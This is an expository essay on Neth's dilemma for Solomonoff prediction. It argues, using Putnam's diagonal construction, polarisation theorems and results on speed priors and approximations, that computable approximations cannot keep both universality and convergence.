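# Neth's dilemma for Solomonoff prediction: why a universal predictor cannot be computed and a computable one is not universal

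## What Solomonoff prediction guarantees, and the two standard objections to it

Solomonoff prediction is a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving longer programs less weight.

Solomonoff prediction belongs to the Bayesian approach to inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before seeing any evidence, and revises it as data arrive. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise the prior but not how to choose it, a gap philosophers call the problem of the priors. Solomonoff's proposal fills this gap with one prior for every purpose. Some of its advocates, including Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, have argued that it solves the problem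 of inductive inference. Hutter also based AIXI, an idealised artificial agent, on Solomonoff prediction.

Critics have long objected that the Solomonoff prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language and that no algorithm can compute it. Defenders reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, and that people can approximate the prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that defenders cannot give both replies at once. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly precisely what the prior guarantees and why.

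### Mixtures and the error bound

Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor assigns a probability to its being a 1. Questions about the weather or share prices fit this format once they are encoded as bits. Neth points out that the encoding is itself a choice, but sets that worry aside. The process that generates the bits, called the source, may be deterministic or random. It determines, for each finite string x, the probability P(x) that the data begin with x.

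Suppose a forecaster does not know the source but has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, perhaps without end. A Bayesian mixture gives every candidate a positive weight, with weights that add up to at most 1, and takes the average:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

The predicted probability of a 1 after x is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. For example, suppose there are only two candidates, a source that always emits 0 and a fair coin, each with weight ½. Ten zeros in a row have probability 1 under the constant source and 1/1,024 under the coin. After those ten zeros, the mixture gives another zero a probability of about 0.9995, because the coin's weight has fallen from ½ to about 0.001.

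Log loss is a standard measure of how much ignorance of the source worsens prediction. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that occurred, its loss in that round is −log₂ q. This is one bit for a fifty-fifty guess, zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, and large for a confident mistake. Probabilities multiply from round to round, so losses add, and the total loss of M on a string x is −log₂ M(x).

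The guarantee now takes two lines. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ w·P(x)

This property is dominance: the mixture gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction, w, of the probability that P gives it. Taking logarithms turns the fraction into a difference:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w)

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any candidate on the list by at most log₂(1/w) bits. In the example above, the mixture loses just under 1 bit on the ten zeros and the constant source loses nothing, so the difference is just within the bound of 1 bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, emphasizes how strong this bound is. It holds on every string, whatever produced it, so it does not assume that the true source is on the list.

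If the data come from P itself, the total expected squared error of the predictions is also bounded. The extra loss, averaged over the strings P might produce, is a sum of one term per round. Measured in natural-logarithm units, each term is at least as large as the squared error of that round's prediction, summed over the two possible next bits. Converting the cap on the extra loss to these units multiplies it by ln 2, about 0.693, so the total expected squared error is at most ln 2 × log₂(1/w), however many rounds there are. For a source of weight 2⁻²⁰, this is about 13.9. Counting the error on only one of the two bits halves the figure to 6.9, so the predicted probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1 in at most about 693 rounds on average.

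Because the total error is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, and with probability one the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. But the bound does not determine when the errors happen. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an environment that emits a long, simple sequence and then switches without warning to something complicated. The switch makes the environment more complex, which lowers its weight in the mixture and raises the bound enough to allow for the late mistakes.

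### The Solomonoff prior

Everything so far depends on which sources are on the list. Solomonoff's idea was to include every computable source, meaning any process whose probabilities an algorithm can calculate to any precision. Examples include coins with a computable bias and sequences such as every 74th binary digit of π. A universal predictor is one whose next-bit probabilities converge, with probability one, to the true ones for every such source.

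The usual definition does not mention a list at all. Fix a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. This is the reference machine, and it amounts to a choice of programming language. It reads its input bits in order and writes its output bits in order, and it cannot erase what it has written. An input is a minimal program for x if it makes the machine print something that begins with x and no shorter initial piece of that input does so. The Solomonoff prior of x is

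S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x

Rathmanner and Hutter explain the formula with coin tosses. A run of L tosses spells out a particular L-bit program with probability 2^(−L), so S(x) is the probability that the reference machine, fed random bits, begins its output with x. Strings with short programs come up far more often, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, halving with each extra bit. Neth and others loosely describe the prior as inversely proportional to complexity. Under inverse proportion, a 20-bit program would get half the weight of a 10-bit program, but it actually gets 1/1,024 of the 10-bit program's weight.

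Adding up over programs is equivalent to mixing over sources. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that the coin-toss definition and the mixture definition yield exactly the same family of priors, provided that the list of sources includes some defective ones as well as the computable ones. Leonid Levin admitted the defective sources because no algorithm can list all and only the computable ones, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Up to a constant factor, the weight of a source is 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. The error bound still holds, so apart from a constant, the total expected squared error is at most K ln 2, which is lower for simple sources than for complex ones.

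The defect is that the Solomonoff prior can lose probability. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. They count towards S(x) but not towards S(x0) or S(x1), so S(x0) and S(x1) can add up to less than S(x). A function that splits probability exactly between continuations is called a measure, and one that may lose some is called a semimeasure. The Solomonoff prior is only a semimeasure, which is awkward for a Bayesian because probabilities that do not add up expose their holder to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

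Normalisation makes the predictions for the next bit sum to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) state the rule in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The empty string gets probability 1, and each string's probability is divided between its continuations in the ratio S(x0) to S(x1). If S(x) is 0.10, S(x0) is 0.06 and S(x1) is 0.02, the raw predictions are 0.6 and 0.2, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. The normalised predictions are 0.75 and 0.25. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so the new prior still dominates every computable source and keeps the error bound.

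### The choice of reference machine

Neth illustrates the first objection with a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then print 1 forever", so one would expect the prior to favour another zero. If, for illustration, the two programs take 10 and 20 bits, this pair gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is a zero. But the definition does not rule out a language in which "ten 0s and then 1s" is a basic command and the two lengths are swapped, which would give odds of 1,024 to 1 for a one.

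Neth calls the two machines "natural" and "gruesome". The second name comes from Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue. Anyone who wants to explain why "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis has to say in which language it is simpler, and the Solomonoff prior has the same problem. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string and any finite continuation, some reference machine makes the prior predict that continuation.

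Their answer is the convergence reply, which is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. It starts from the invariance theorem. Any universal machine U can imitate any other, U′, by means of a translation program of some fixed length, say c bits. Put the translator in front of a program for U′ and the result is a program for U with the same output, only c bits longer. The complexity of a string therefore differs between the two machines by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. In terms of the priors,

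S(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · S′(x)

and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. Each prior dominates the other, and on no string, however long, can their total log losses differ by more than the length of a translator.

The step from bounded losses to agreement uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. One prior is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. If two reasoners update on the same data, and the first one's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the second one's, then the first must give probability one to their coming to agree. They agree in the strong sense that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all events, including events about the entire future, shrinks to zero.

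Neth applies the theorem directly to pairs of Solomonoff priors, normalised into measures. This requires slightly more than the inequality above, because normalisation raises both sides, possibly by different amounts. It is safer to compare each prior with the source of the data. Let the data come from any computable source P. Each normalised prior dominates P, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to each of them. With probability one, the predictions of both priors therefore approach those of P, and so approach each other. For the unnormalised priors, Hutter and Muchnik (2006) state the matching result for next-bit predictions in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. We can therefore safely reply that, for data from any computable source, the predictions of any two Solomonoff predictors converge with probability one.

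Convergence is guaranteed only with probability one. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a Solomonoff-type prior that fails to converge on a particular sequence, even though that sequence passes every algorithmic test of randomness for its source. The set of such sequences has probability zero, and Bayesian convergence theorems generally have exceptions of this kind, so Neth does not treat this one as an objection to the reply.

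The short run is a more serious problem. For any two fixed machines, the constant c eventually looks small as the amount of data grows. But if the data are fixed first, Sterkenburg notes, the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to the data can be anything, depending on the machines chosen. Hutter expects the constant to be of reasonable size for natural machines, but he counts a hundred bits as reasonable, and "maybe even" 2³⁰, about a billion. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all prior scientific knowledge in front of the string, so that every prediction starts from a long one. This helps against a machine chosen without regard to that knowledge, but not against a gruesome machine built to go wrong just after the knowledge ends. Neth sets the short run aside and grants, for the sake of argument, that long-run agreement gives the prior a worthwhile kind of objectivity.

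### Uncomputability and approximation

The second objection is that nobody can use the prior. To calculate S(x) exactly one would have to know, for every possible input, whether the reference machine will ever print x. Some inputs keep the machine running with no sign of whether more output is on its way, and no algorithm can settle such cases in general. (Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 gives another proof that the prior is uncomputable.)

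There are degrees of uncomputability, however, and three matter here. A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any requested precision. For example, a user who asks for an error below one in a thousand gets a number and knows that it is that accurate.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approximate it ever more closely from below, though the remaining error is unknown. The unnormalised prior is lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter sketch an algorithm that runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds each program's weight to a running total once that program has printed x. The total never falls, and it converges to S(x). We can't tell at any stage how much weight remains to be added, because a short program, which has a large weight, may print x only after a trillion steps.

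Limit computability is the weakest of the three grades. An algorithm produces a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but without any guarantee that each step improves on the last. The Solomonoff prior's predictions have this grade because each is a ratio, S(x1)/S(x), and the estimates of its numerator and denominator rise at different rates. Suppose the running totals are 1/64 and 2/64, which gives an estimate of 0.5. If the algorithm then finds a five-bit program that prints x0, the denominator rises to 4/64 and the estimate falls to 0.25. If it next finds a four-bit program that prints x1, both totals gain 4/64 and the estimate rises to 0.625. Leike and Hutter proved that the next-bit predictions and the normalised prior are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. The prior probability of a whole string is lower semicomputable, but a forecaster needs the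 next-bit predictions, and normalising the prior to make it a proper measure removes its lower semicomputability.

Defenders answer with the approximation reply, which holds that an uncomputable ideal is still useful because people can approximate it. One simple method is to search for programs that print the string, stop after a fixed time, and use the shortest one found. As the time limit grows without bound, the length of that program tends to the string's true complexity. Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of each program's running time to its length, which excludes short programs that run forever. In a 1997 remark that Neth quotes, Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, despite its incomputability, "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", a description that Sterkenburg disputes. Solomonoff went further in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*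 in 2009, writing that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

Rathmanner and Hutter compare the situation to chess. Searching the whole game tree would give perfect play, but no computer will ever manage it. Deep Blue still beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a much smaller tree and using good rules of thumb. The comparison shows that an unreachable ideal can guide useful work. It is weaker on the point at issue, because perfect chess needs only a finite calculation, though one that is too long to carry out, while no finite calculation yields the Solomonoff prior. Rathmanner and Hutter partly concede this, saying that useful approximations may be more likely for problems that are merely infeasible than for incomputable ones.

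The two replies are about different objects. The convergence reply concerns the Solomonoff priors themselves, which cannot be computed. Their predictions converge as the data grow, whichever two reference machines are chosen. The approximation reply replaces these priors with a program that stops and returns a number. Convergence rests on dominance, and a Solomonoff prior dominates every computable source because its sum includes every program. A search that stops after a fixed time has examined only finitely many programs, so this reason for dominance does not apply to it.

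## Testing whether computable approximations must agree: Neth's argument step by step

A search that stops after a fixed time lacks the usual reason for dominance. Neth goes further and argues that no approximation, however sophisticated, can dominate every computable source. The argument relies only on two features that any usable approximation needs, so it applies regardless of how the approximation works.

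Neth requires the approximation to be computable, since people want to calculate with it. It must also be a measure rather than a semimeasure, for two standard Bayesian reasons. Probabilities that don't add up lead to a guaranteed betting loss, and some set of probabilities that do add up is certain to be more accurate. Neth assumes nothing else about the approximation.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

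The central step comes from Hilary Putnam's 1963 attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to define by formal rules how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out two conditions Putnam placed on such a definition. First, if the data keep following some computable pattern, the probability that the next item follows it too must eventually rise above ½ and stay there. Second, at any stage it must be possible to calculate how many more confirming items would lift that probability above ½. Putnam proved that no assignment of probabilities meets both conditions. Later writers usually replace the second condition with a stronger and simpler one, that the probabilities be computable, which makes the proof very short.

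For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. The first bit is 0. Each later bit is 1 if p gives a 1 a probability below ½ at that step, and 0 otherwise. We call this the diagonal sequence of p, or D. D is computable because a program for it needs only the program for p and a short loop that picks the bit p does not favour.

After the first bit, p never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½, so it gives the first n bits of D a probability of at most 2^(−(n−1)). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so p gives the whole sequence probability zero. Although a deterministic program generates D, p predicts each bit after the first no better than a coin toss would, so p is not a universal predictor. The same argument fails for a Solomonoff prior only because no algorithm can calculate the predictions that the loop would need.

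Putnam thought that scientists could do better with a different kind of method, in which they propose hypotheses over time and always rely on the earliest one that the data have not refuted. This method eventually settles on the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is computable and somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that no algorithm can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so a complete stream of proposals would be uncomputable. If the stream is computable, the diagonal construction defeats the method just as it defeats Carnap's. Replacing Bayesian methods with another computable method therefore does not avoid the problem.

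### Two approximations that never agree

Suppose two people run different computable approximations, p and p′. They may have started from different reference machines, or from the same machine with different shortcuts. Each approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but p′ can give positive probability to the diagonal sequence of p. If it does, p′ is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement. Neth concludes that the two approximations "might yield different verdicts forever".

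Neth's own illustration pairs a fair coin with a predictor that is certain of an endless run of zeros. Few people would accept either as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction, since neither learns anything. A better test case is Laplace's rule, an old and sensible learning method. After n bits it gives a 1 the probability

(number of ones so far + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule starts at ½ and moves towards the observed frequency, so it learns the bias of any coin. Its diagonal sequence starts with a 0. The rule then gives a 1 the probability 1/3, so the next bit is a 1. After 01 the probability of a 1 is exactly ½, so the next bit is a 0, and after 010 it is 2/5, so the next is a 1. The full sequence is 010101…. The rule gives the first ten bits a probability of 1/2,772, lower than the 1/1,024 that a fair coin gives them.

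Let a second predictor put half its weight on the alternating sequence and half on Laplace's rule. If the data do alternate, the two predictors give the correct next bit these probabilities:

| Bits seen | Laplace's rule | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.9998 |

The two predictors' predictions never converge. After 100 bits, Laplace's rule still gives the correct bit a probability of 0.5, while the second predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰. Over the first ten bits, the total log loss is about 11.4 bits for Laplace's rule and just under 1 bit for the second predictor.

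The second predictor isn't universal either. After an opening 0, it assigns probability 7/9 to a 1, so its diagonal sequence continues with another 0. This second 0 rules out the alternating sequence, and from then on the predictor behaves like Laplace's rule. The second predictor's full diagonal sequence is 0011010101…, which both predictors fail to learn. Adding this sequence to the mixture would produce a third predictor with another diagonal sequence, and so on without end.

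### Polarisation

Neth strengthens the argument with a theorem about polarisation. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show that two ideally rational people who share an endless stream of evidence can still move further apart in their opinions.

Nielsen and Stewart's theorem compares two priors, P and Q, such that any finite string possible under P is also possible under Q. P always splits into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and a part with weight 1 − δ that sits on an event to which Q gives probability zero. The theorem concerns the largest gap, across all events, between the two priors' updated probabilities. As evidence accumulates, P gives probability δ to this gap shrinking to 0 and probability 1 − δ to it growing to 1, the largest value possible. P therefore gives probability zero to any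 other outcome, such as the gap settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the special case in which δ is 1.

In the Laplace example, the second predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence, which has probability zero under Laplace's rule. So δ is ½, and anyone who adopts the second predictor must give even odds to full agreement and to maximal disagreement with a user of Laplace's rule. The user of Laplace's rule, however, must give probability one to agreement, because the second predictor dominates Laplace's rule.

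### A rival for every approximation

Neth claims only that two approximations might fail to converge. The Laplace example points to a stronger conclusion, because its recipe works for every computable predictor. Take any such p, with diagonal sequence D, and define a rival q as an equal mixture of the two:

q(x) = ½·p(x) + ½·D(x)

Here D(x) is 1 if D begins with x and 0 if it does not. The rival is computable because both halves are.

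Since q(x) is always at least half of p(x), q's total log loss exceeds p's by at most one bit on any string. On D, q(x) never falls below ½, so q loses at most one bit in total, while p loses at least one bit in every round after the first. Because q's total loss is finite, its probability for the correct next bit must approach 1, while p's never exceeds ½. So every computable approximation has a computable rival that loses at most one bit more on any string and disagrees with it forever on some computable sequence.

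The standards that recommend p give a defender little basis for rejecting q as a contrived predictor rather than an approximation to the Solomonoff prior. q dominates every source that p dominates, with half the fraction. It also gives D a positive probability, as every Solomonoff prior does but p does not. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to the Solomonoff prior for some reference machine, because one can design the machine so that, within the chosen limits, it runs only that predictor. To exclude q, then, a defender needs a reason to prefer some reference machines to others, and the convergence reply was supposed to make such a reason unnecessary.

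This is the first horn of Neth's dilemma. A defender who relies on approximations can no longer say that the choice of reference machine stops mattering with enough data. Predictions based on a natural machine and a gruesome one may differ forever, so the defender has to explain what is wrong with the gruesome one. Even with a convincing explanation, the defender would still have to choose between different ways of approximating the same prior, and that choice may never stop mattering either.

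The second horn applies to a defender who still appeals to convergence. On this view, a Solomonoff prior is good because it gives positive probability to every computable sequence and eventually agrees with every other Solomonoff prior. No computable measure gives positive probability to every computable sequence, so a prior with this merit must be uncomputable. Neth therefore sees no clear point in using a computable approximation to guide inference, since it lacks what made the prior attractive.

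### Three repairs

The diagonal construction, as Neth gives it, has a small gap. It requires comparing the probability of a 1 with ½, and an algorithm cannot always do this for a computable number. If the probability is exactly ½, an algorithm can place it between 0.49 and 0.51, then between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, without ever establishing whether it is below ½. Laplace's rule gives exact fractions, so the problem does not arise there, but for other predictors the comparison could run forever.

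The repair is to calculate the probability only to within 0.1, and to append a 1 if the estimate is below ½ and a 0 otherwise. Each bit chosen in this way has a true probability below 0.6. The opening 0 is fixed in advance, so the first n bits have a probability of at most 0.6^(n−1), which still shrinks to zero. The rival still works too: its probability for the correct bit tends to 1 while that of p stays below 0.6, so the gap ends up at about 0.4 or more. (If p gives some finite string probability zero, no construction is necessary, because any computable sequence that begins with that string will do.)

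Two predictors can agree about the next bit even when absolute continuity fails. The distance in the polarisation theorem covers all events, including events about the entire infinite future, but a predictor's user may care only about the next bit.

For example, one coin is fair and another lands 1 in round n with probability ½ + 1/(2√(n+1)). The second coin's probability of a 1 is 0.75 in round 3, 0.55 in round 99 and 0.505 in round 9,999, so the next-bit predictions for the two coins converge. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) cites a classical theorem that determines whether absolute continuity holds in such cases. It uses the Hellinger distance, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. If two measures give every finite string a positive probability, the first is absolutely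 continuous with respect to the second exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their next-bit predictions have a finite sum with probability one under the first.

When one prediction is ½ and the other differs by a small amount ε, the squared distance is about ε². For the two coins this is roughly 1/(4(n+1)) in round n. These terms shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, so absolute continuity fails. Believers in the two coins must therefore give positive probability to polarising, even though their forecasts of the next toss become almost identical.

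The Solomonoff prior can also predict well when absolute continuity fails. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The prior predicts the tosses well because it dominates the coins with rational biases, some of which are arbitrarily close to the true bias.

So Neth's premises about probability zero do not by themselves establish lasting disagreement about the next bit, but the diagonal case shows it directly. When the data alternate, the squared Hellinger distance between Laplace's rule and its rival stays at about 0.59 or more in each round, and the rival keeps giving the correct bit a probability about 0.5 higher than Laplace's rule does.

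The last repair is to Neth's contrasting claim that Solomonoff priors do agree. Neth infers this from dominance between pairs of priors, but normalisation can invalidate the inference, because the product of the correction factors for lost probability may grow without limit, and at different rates for different machines.

Neth doesn't need this inference, because it is enough to compare each prior with the source of the data, which is safer. A diagonal sequence is a computable source, so on D any two Solomonoff predictors become nearly certain of the correct next bit, while p and q stay far apart. Sterkenburg, who accepts the observation behind the dilemma, also states that observation for data from a computable source.

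### Admitting only approximations that agree

A defender could try to restore convergence by accepting only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another, meaning that they agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that this gives up universality. Every approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so the whole group must rule out that sequence before any data arrive. A group that includes Laplace's rule, for example, must give probability zero to endless alternation. Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid this kind of assumption. In the mixture construction, accepting p also means rejecting q, even though q is never more than one bit worse than p and is better on D by an amount that grows without limit.

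Carnap accepted restrictions of this sort. Sterkenburg reports that he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a law about the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the law, so an adequate reconstruction of them must be able to as well. Carnap's answer works for someone who has a view about which patterns matter, but not for someone who recommends a predictor because it can learn every computable pattern. It also doesn't justify using Laplace's rule, which can't learn alternation, even though alternation is a law of finite span in which each bit depends only on the one before it.

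Neth thinks the argument does not threaten subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions. They never claimed that all reasonable people would converge, and Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that the lack of such a guarantee "does not distress me". Nielsen and Stewart similarly deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, which they think assumes a great deal of initial agreement. They discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that shared decisions about what gets probability zero might help define a scientific community. If so, its members could expect their opinions to converge, but only because they had agreed in advance about what to rule out. Neth argues against the claim that one prior can be universal or objective without any such agreement.

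## Judging the replies: what an approximation keeps and what it loses

No advocate of Solomonoff prediction appears to have published a point-by-point answer to Neth. Sterkenburg reaches much the same conclusion as Neth from the failure of approximations to converge. Defenders still have several possible replies, some of which Neth discusses. Others rest on theorems about particular approximations.

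### Holding the prior and reporting it by computer

A referee of Neth's paper suggested that a person might hold the Solomonoff prior and use a computable approximation only to report it. The beliefs of two such people would converge even if their reports did not. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an uncomputable prior at all. This doubt depends on the assumption that no brain or machine can go beyond what a Turing machine can compute.

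The reply has a problem even without that assumption. If the data follow the diagonal sequence of the reporting tool, the person becomes nearly certain of each next bit, but the reported probability of the correct bit never rises above ½ after the first round. The reports therefore misstate the person's beliefs forever, and anyone who relies on the reports to make decisions gains nothing from those beliefs.

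### Computing for longer

For any fixed string, the estimates of a Solomonoff prior's next-bit prediction eventually converge to the right value. A defender could therefore propose spending more time computing in each round than in the last.

But a forecaster has to stop the approximation before the next bit arrives. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the estimates together form a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. Suppose the forecaster runs the algorithm for 2ⁿ steps in round n. A program can generate a diagonal sequence by repeating those steps in each round and printing the bit that the estimate does not favour. A computable schedule that grows faster also has a diagonal sequence, though a different one. If no computable rule decides when to stop, the prior is not within practical reach.

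Stopping the approximation at random doesn't help either. If an algorithm can calculate the chance of stopping at each point, it can also calculate the average prediction, and the diagonal construction works on that average. On the resulting sequence, the average probability of the correct bit stays below 0.6, so the predictions don't converge with probability one. If they did, that average would approach 1.

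A more cautious forecaster cannot rely on waiting until the computation establishes that the prior gives some bit a probability above ½. This would work if the prior's predictions were lower semicomputable, because an estimate from below that had passed ½ could never fall back. Leike and Hutter showed that the predictions are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If they were, we could write 1s until the estimate showed that the probability of another 1 exceeded ½. This would have to happen at some point, because the prior's probability for another 1 approaches 1 on an endless run of 1s. We could then write a 0 instead, start a new run of 1s, and repeat. The prior would favour the wrong bit before every 0 in the resulting computable sequence, so its predictions would never converge to the correct ones, which contradicts its universality.

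### The prior as an ideal

Solomonoff's "gold standard" remark suggests a more modest defence. Sterkenburg compares it to ideal epistemology, which studies norms that limited reasoners can approach but never satisfy. Raising the limits on program length and running time brings an approximation closer to a given Solomonoff prior. Perhaps this describes how machine learning has progressed and also gives researchers a goal.

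Sterkenburg is sceptical of both the description and the advice. The description excludes no computable predictor, since each one counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine. The advice doesn't specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approach, or which approximations will do better in the short term. On this view, it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Adding "and favour the simple ones" changes little, because every predictor already favours whatever is short by some measure of description length.

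This is slightly too harsh on someone who has already settled on a reference machine. Adding a hypothesis to a mixture increases its total prediction loss by at most a fixed number of bits and can reduce it by an unlimited number, as adding the alternating sequence to Laplace's rule did. So the advice has some content, but it doesn't settle whether to add alternation, repetition every third bit, or Putnam's law about prime-numbered positions first. Choosing among them requires a view about which patterns are likely, and Sterkenburg recommends that designers of learning methods think about that directly.

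### Settling for a smaller class

A defender can also give up universality and ask only for a predictor that learns every source in some smaller class. Time limits make this possible. The predictor uses a list of all programs that calculate next-bit probabilities and gives the k-th program a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If a program takes more than n² steps in round n, the predictor stops it and uses ½ in place of its answer.

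The resulting mixture is computable and dominates every source on the list. Its predictions therefore converge with probability one for each of those sources, and two people who weight the list differently will agree in the long run about data from any of them. The mixture still has a diagonal sequence, but no program on the list can produce it within the time limit, because the mixture would then have learned it. A defender can therefore give the convergence reply for this class while using a computable predictor.

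The limit of n² steps is arbitrary. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied priors that penalise slow programs without cutting them off. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the first speed prior in 2002. The new version divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x) over all minimal programs p for x

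Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024,000 steps gets the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 1,000.

Filan and colleagues proved that this prior learns every deterministic sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length. If the predictor always guesses the likelier bit, the number of mistakes it makes in the first n rounds grows no faster than log n, so mistakes may continue forever but must become rarer. A Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence. The speed prior has a weaker guarantee because even the true program loses weight as its running time grows, instead of keeping a fixed fraction of the prior's probability. Filan and colleagues also proved a weaker bound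 for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

The speed prior is computable, but the best algorithm that Filan and colleagues found takes doubly exponential time, and they proved that no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. Their proof uses Putnam's argument. If the prior were computable in polynomial time, its diagonal sequence would be too, and the predictor would get every bit of that sequence wrong, even though it is supposed to make only logarithmically many mistakes. Filan and colleagues remark that the speed priors and the Solomonoff prior each predict every sequence in some class and so cannot belong to that class themselves. If the class contains everything computable, the predictor must therefore be uncomputable.

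Schmidhuber's original prior takes less computation on sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, because an algorithm can also calculate the prior's predictions along them in polynomial time. But the forecaster doesn't know in advance which polynomial, and Filan and colleagues left open how well this prior predicts random sources. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk had instead fixed the polynomial beforehand. His predictor runs in polynomial time, but it can miss sources that need a slightly larger polynomial.

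All these predictors assume that the source is computable and quick to compute, and universality was supposed to avoid extra assumptions of this sort. The assumption may well be reasonable for most data that people care about. It also restricts the choice of reference machine, because Filan and colleagues assume that theirs can imitate other machines with only a polynomial slowdown. A gruesome machine that ran certain programs extremely slowly would break the guarantee, so the defender needs a reason to exclude it.

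### How much error an approximation adds

An approximation that cannot be universal might still be close enough. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much error a small departure from the ideal can cause. Their ideal is a mixture ξ of all computable measures, each weighted in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the measure's shortest program. They quantify the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, η, which is the expected total extra log loss, in bits, from using the approximation instead of ξ on data drawn from ξ.

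If η is finite, then for every source of weight w,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.097 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

where 1.097 is the rounded value of e ln 2/(e − 1). The first term is close to the exact mixture's own bound, and the second is the price of approximating. For a source of weight 2⁻²⁰ and an η of only 0.01, the bound is about 11,520, against 13.9 for the exact mixture.

Dividing by w makes the bound weak for sources with small weights. Drawing data from ξ is equivalent to picking a source at random according to the weights and then drawing data from that source. A source of weight 2⁻²⁰ is picked about once in a million draws, so a predictor can do very badly on it while adding almost nothing to η.

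Li and Teng show that such predictors exist. Suppose ξ gives probability 2⁻²⁰ to the opening stretch of a deterministic sequence. The new predictor copies ξ everywhere except in the 10,485 rounds after that opening, where it predicts fifty-fifty. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and ξ gives a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ to the data reaching it, so η stays below 0.01. But if the data do follow the sequence, each altered prediction adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,200. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable sequences allow a construction of this kind, with added error on the scale of η/w, so no one can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

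The approximation does much better on average. When the sources are averaged using the weights in ξ, its excess error over the exact mixture is at most (ln 2)η, or about 0.007 in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models score well on broad benchmarks but still fail in rare situations.

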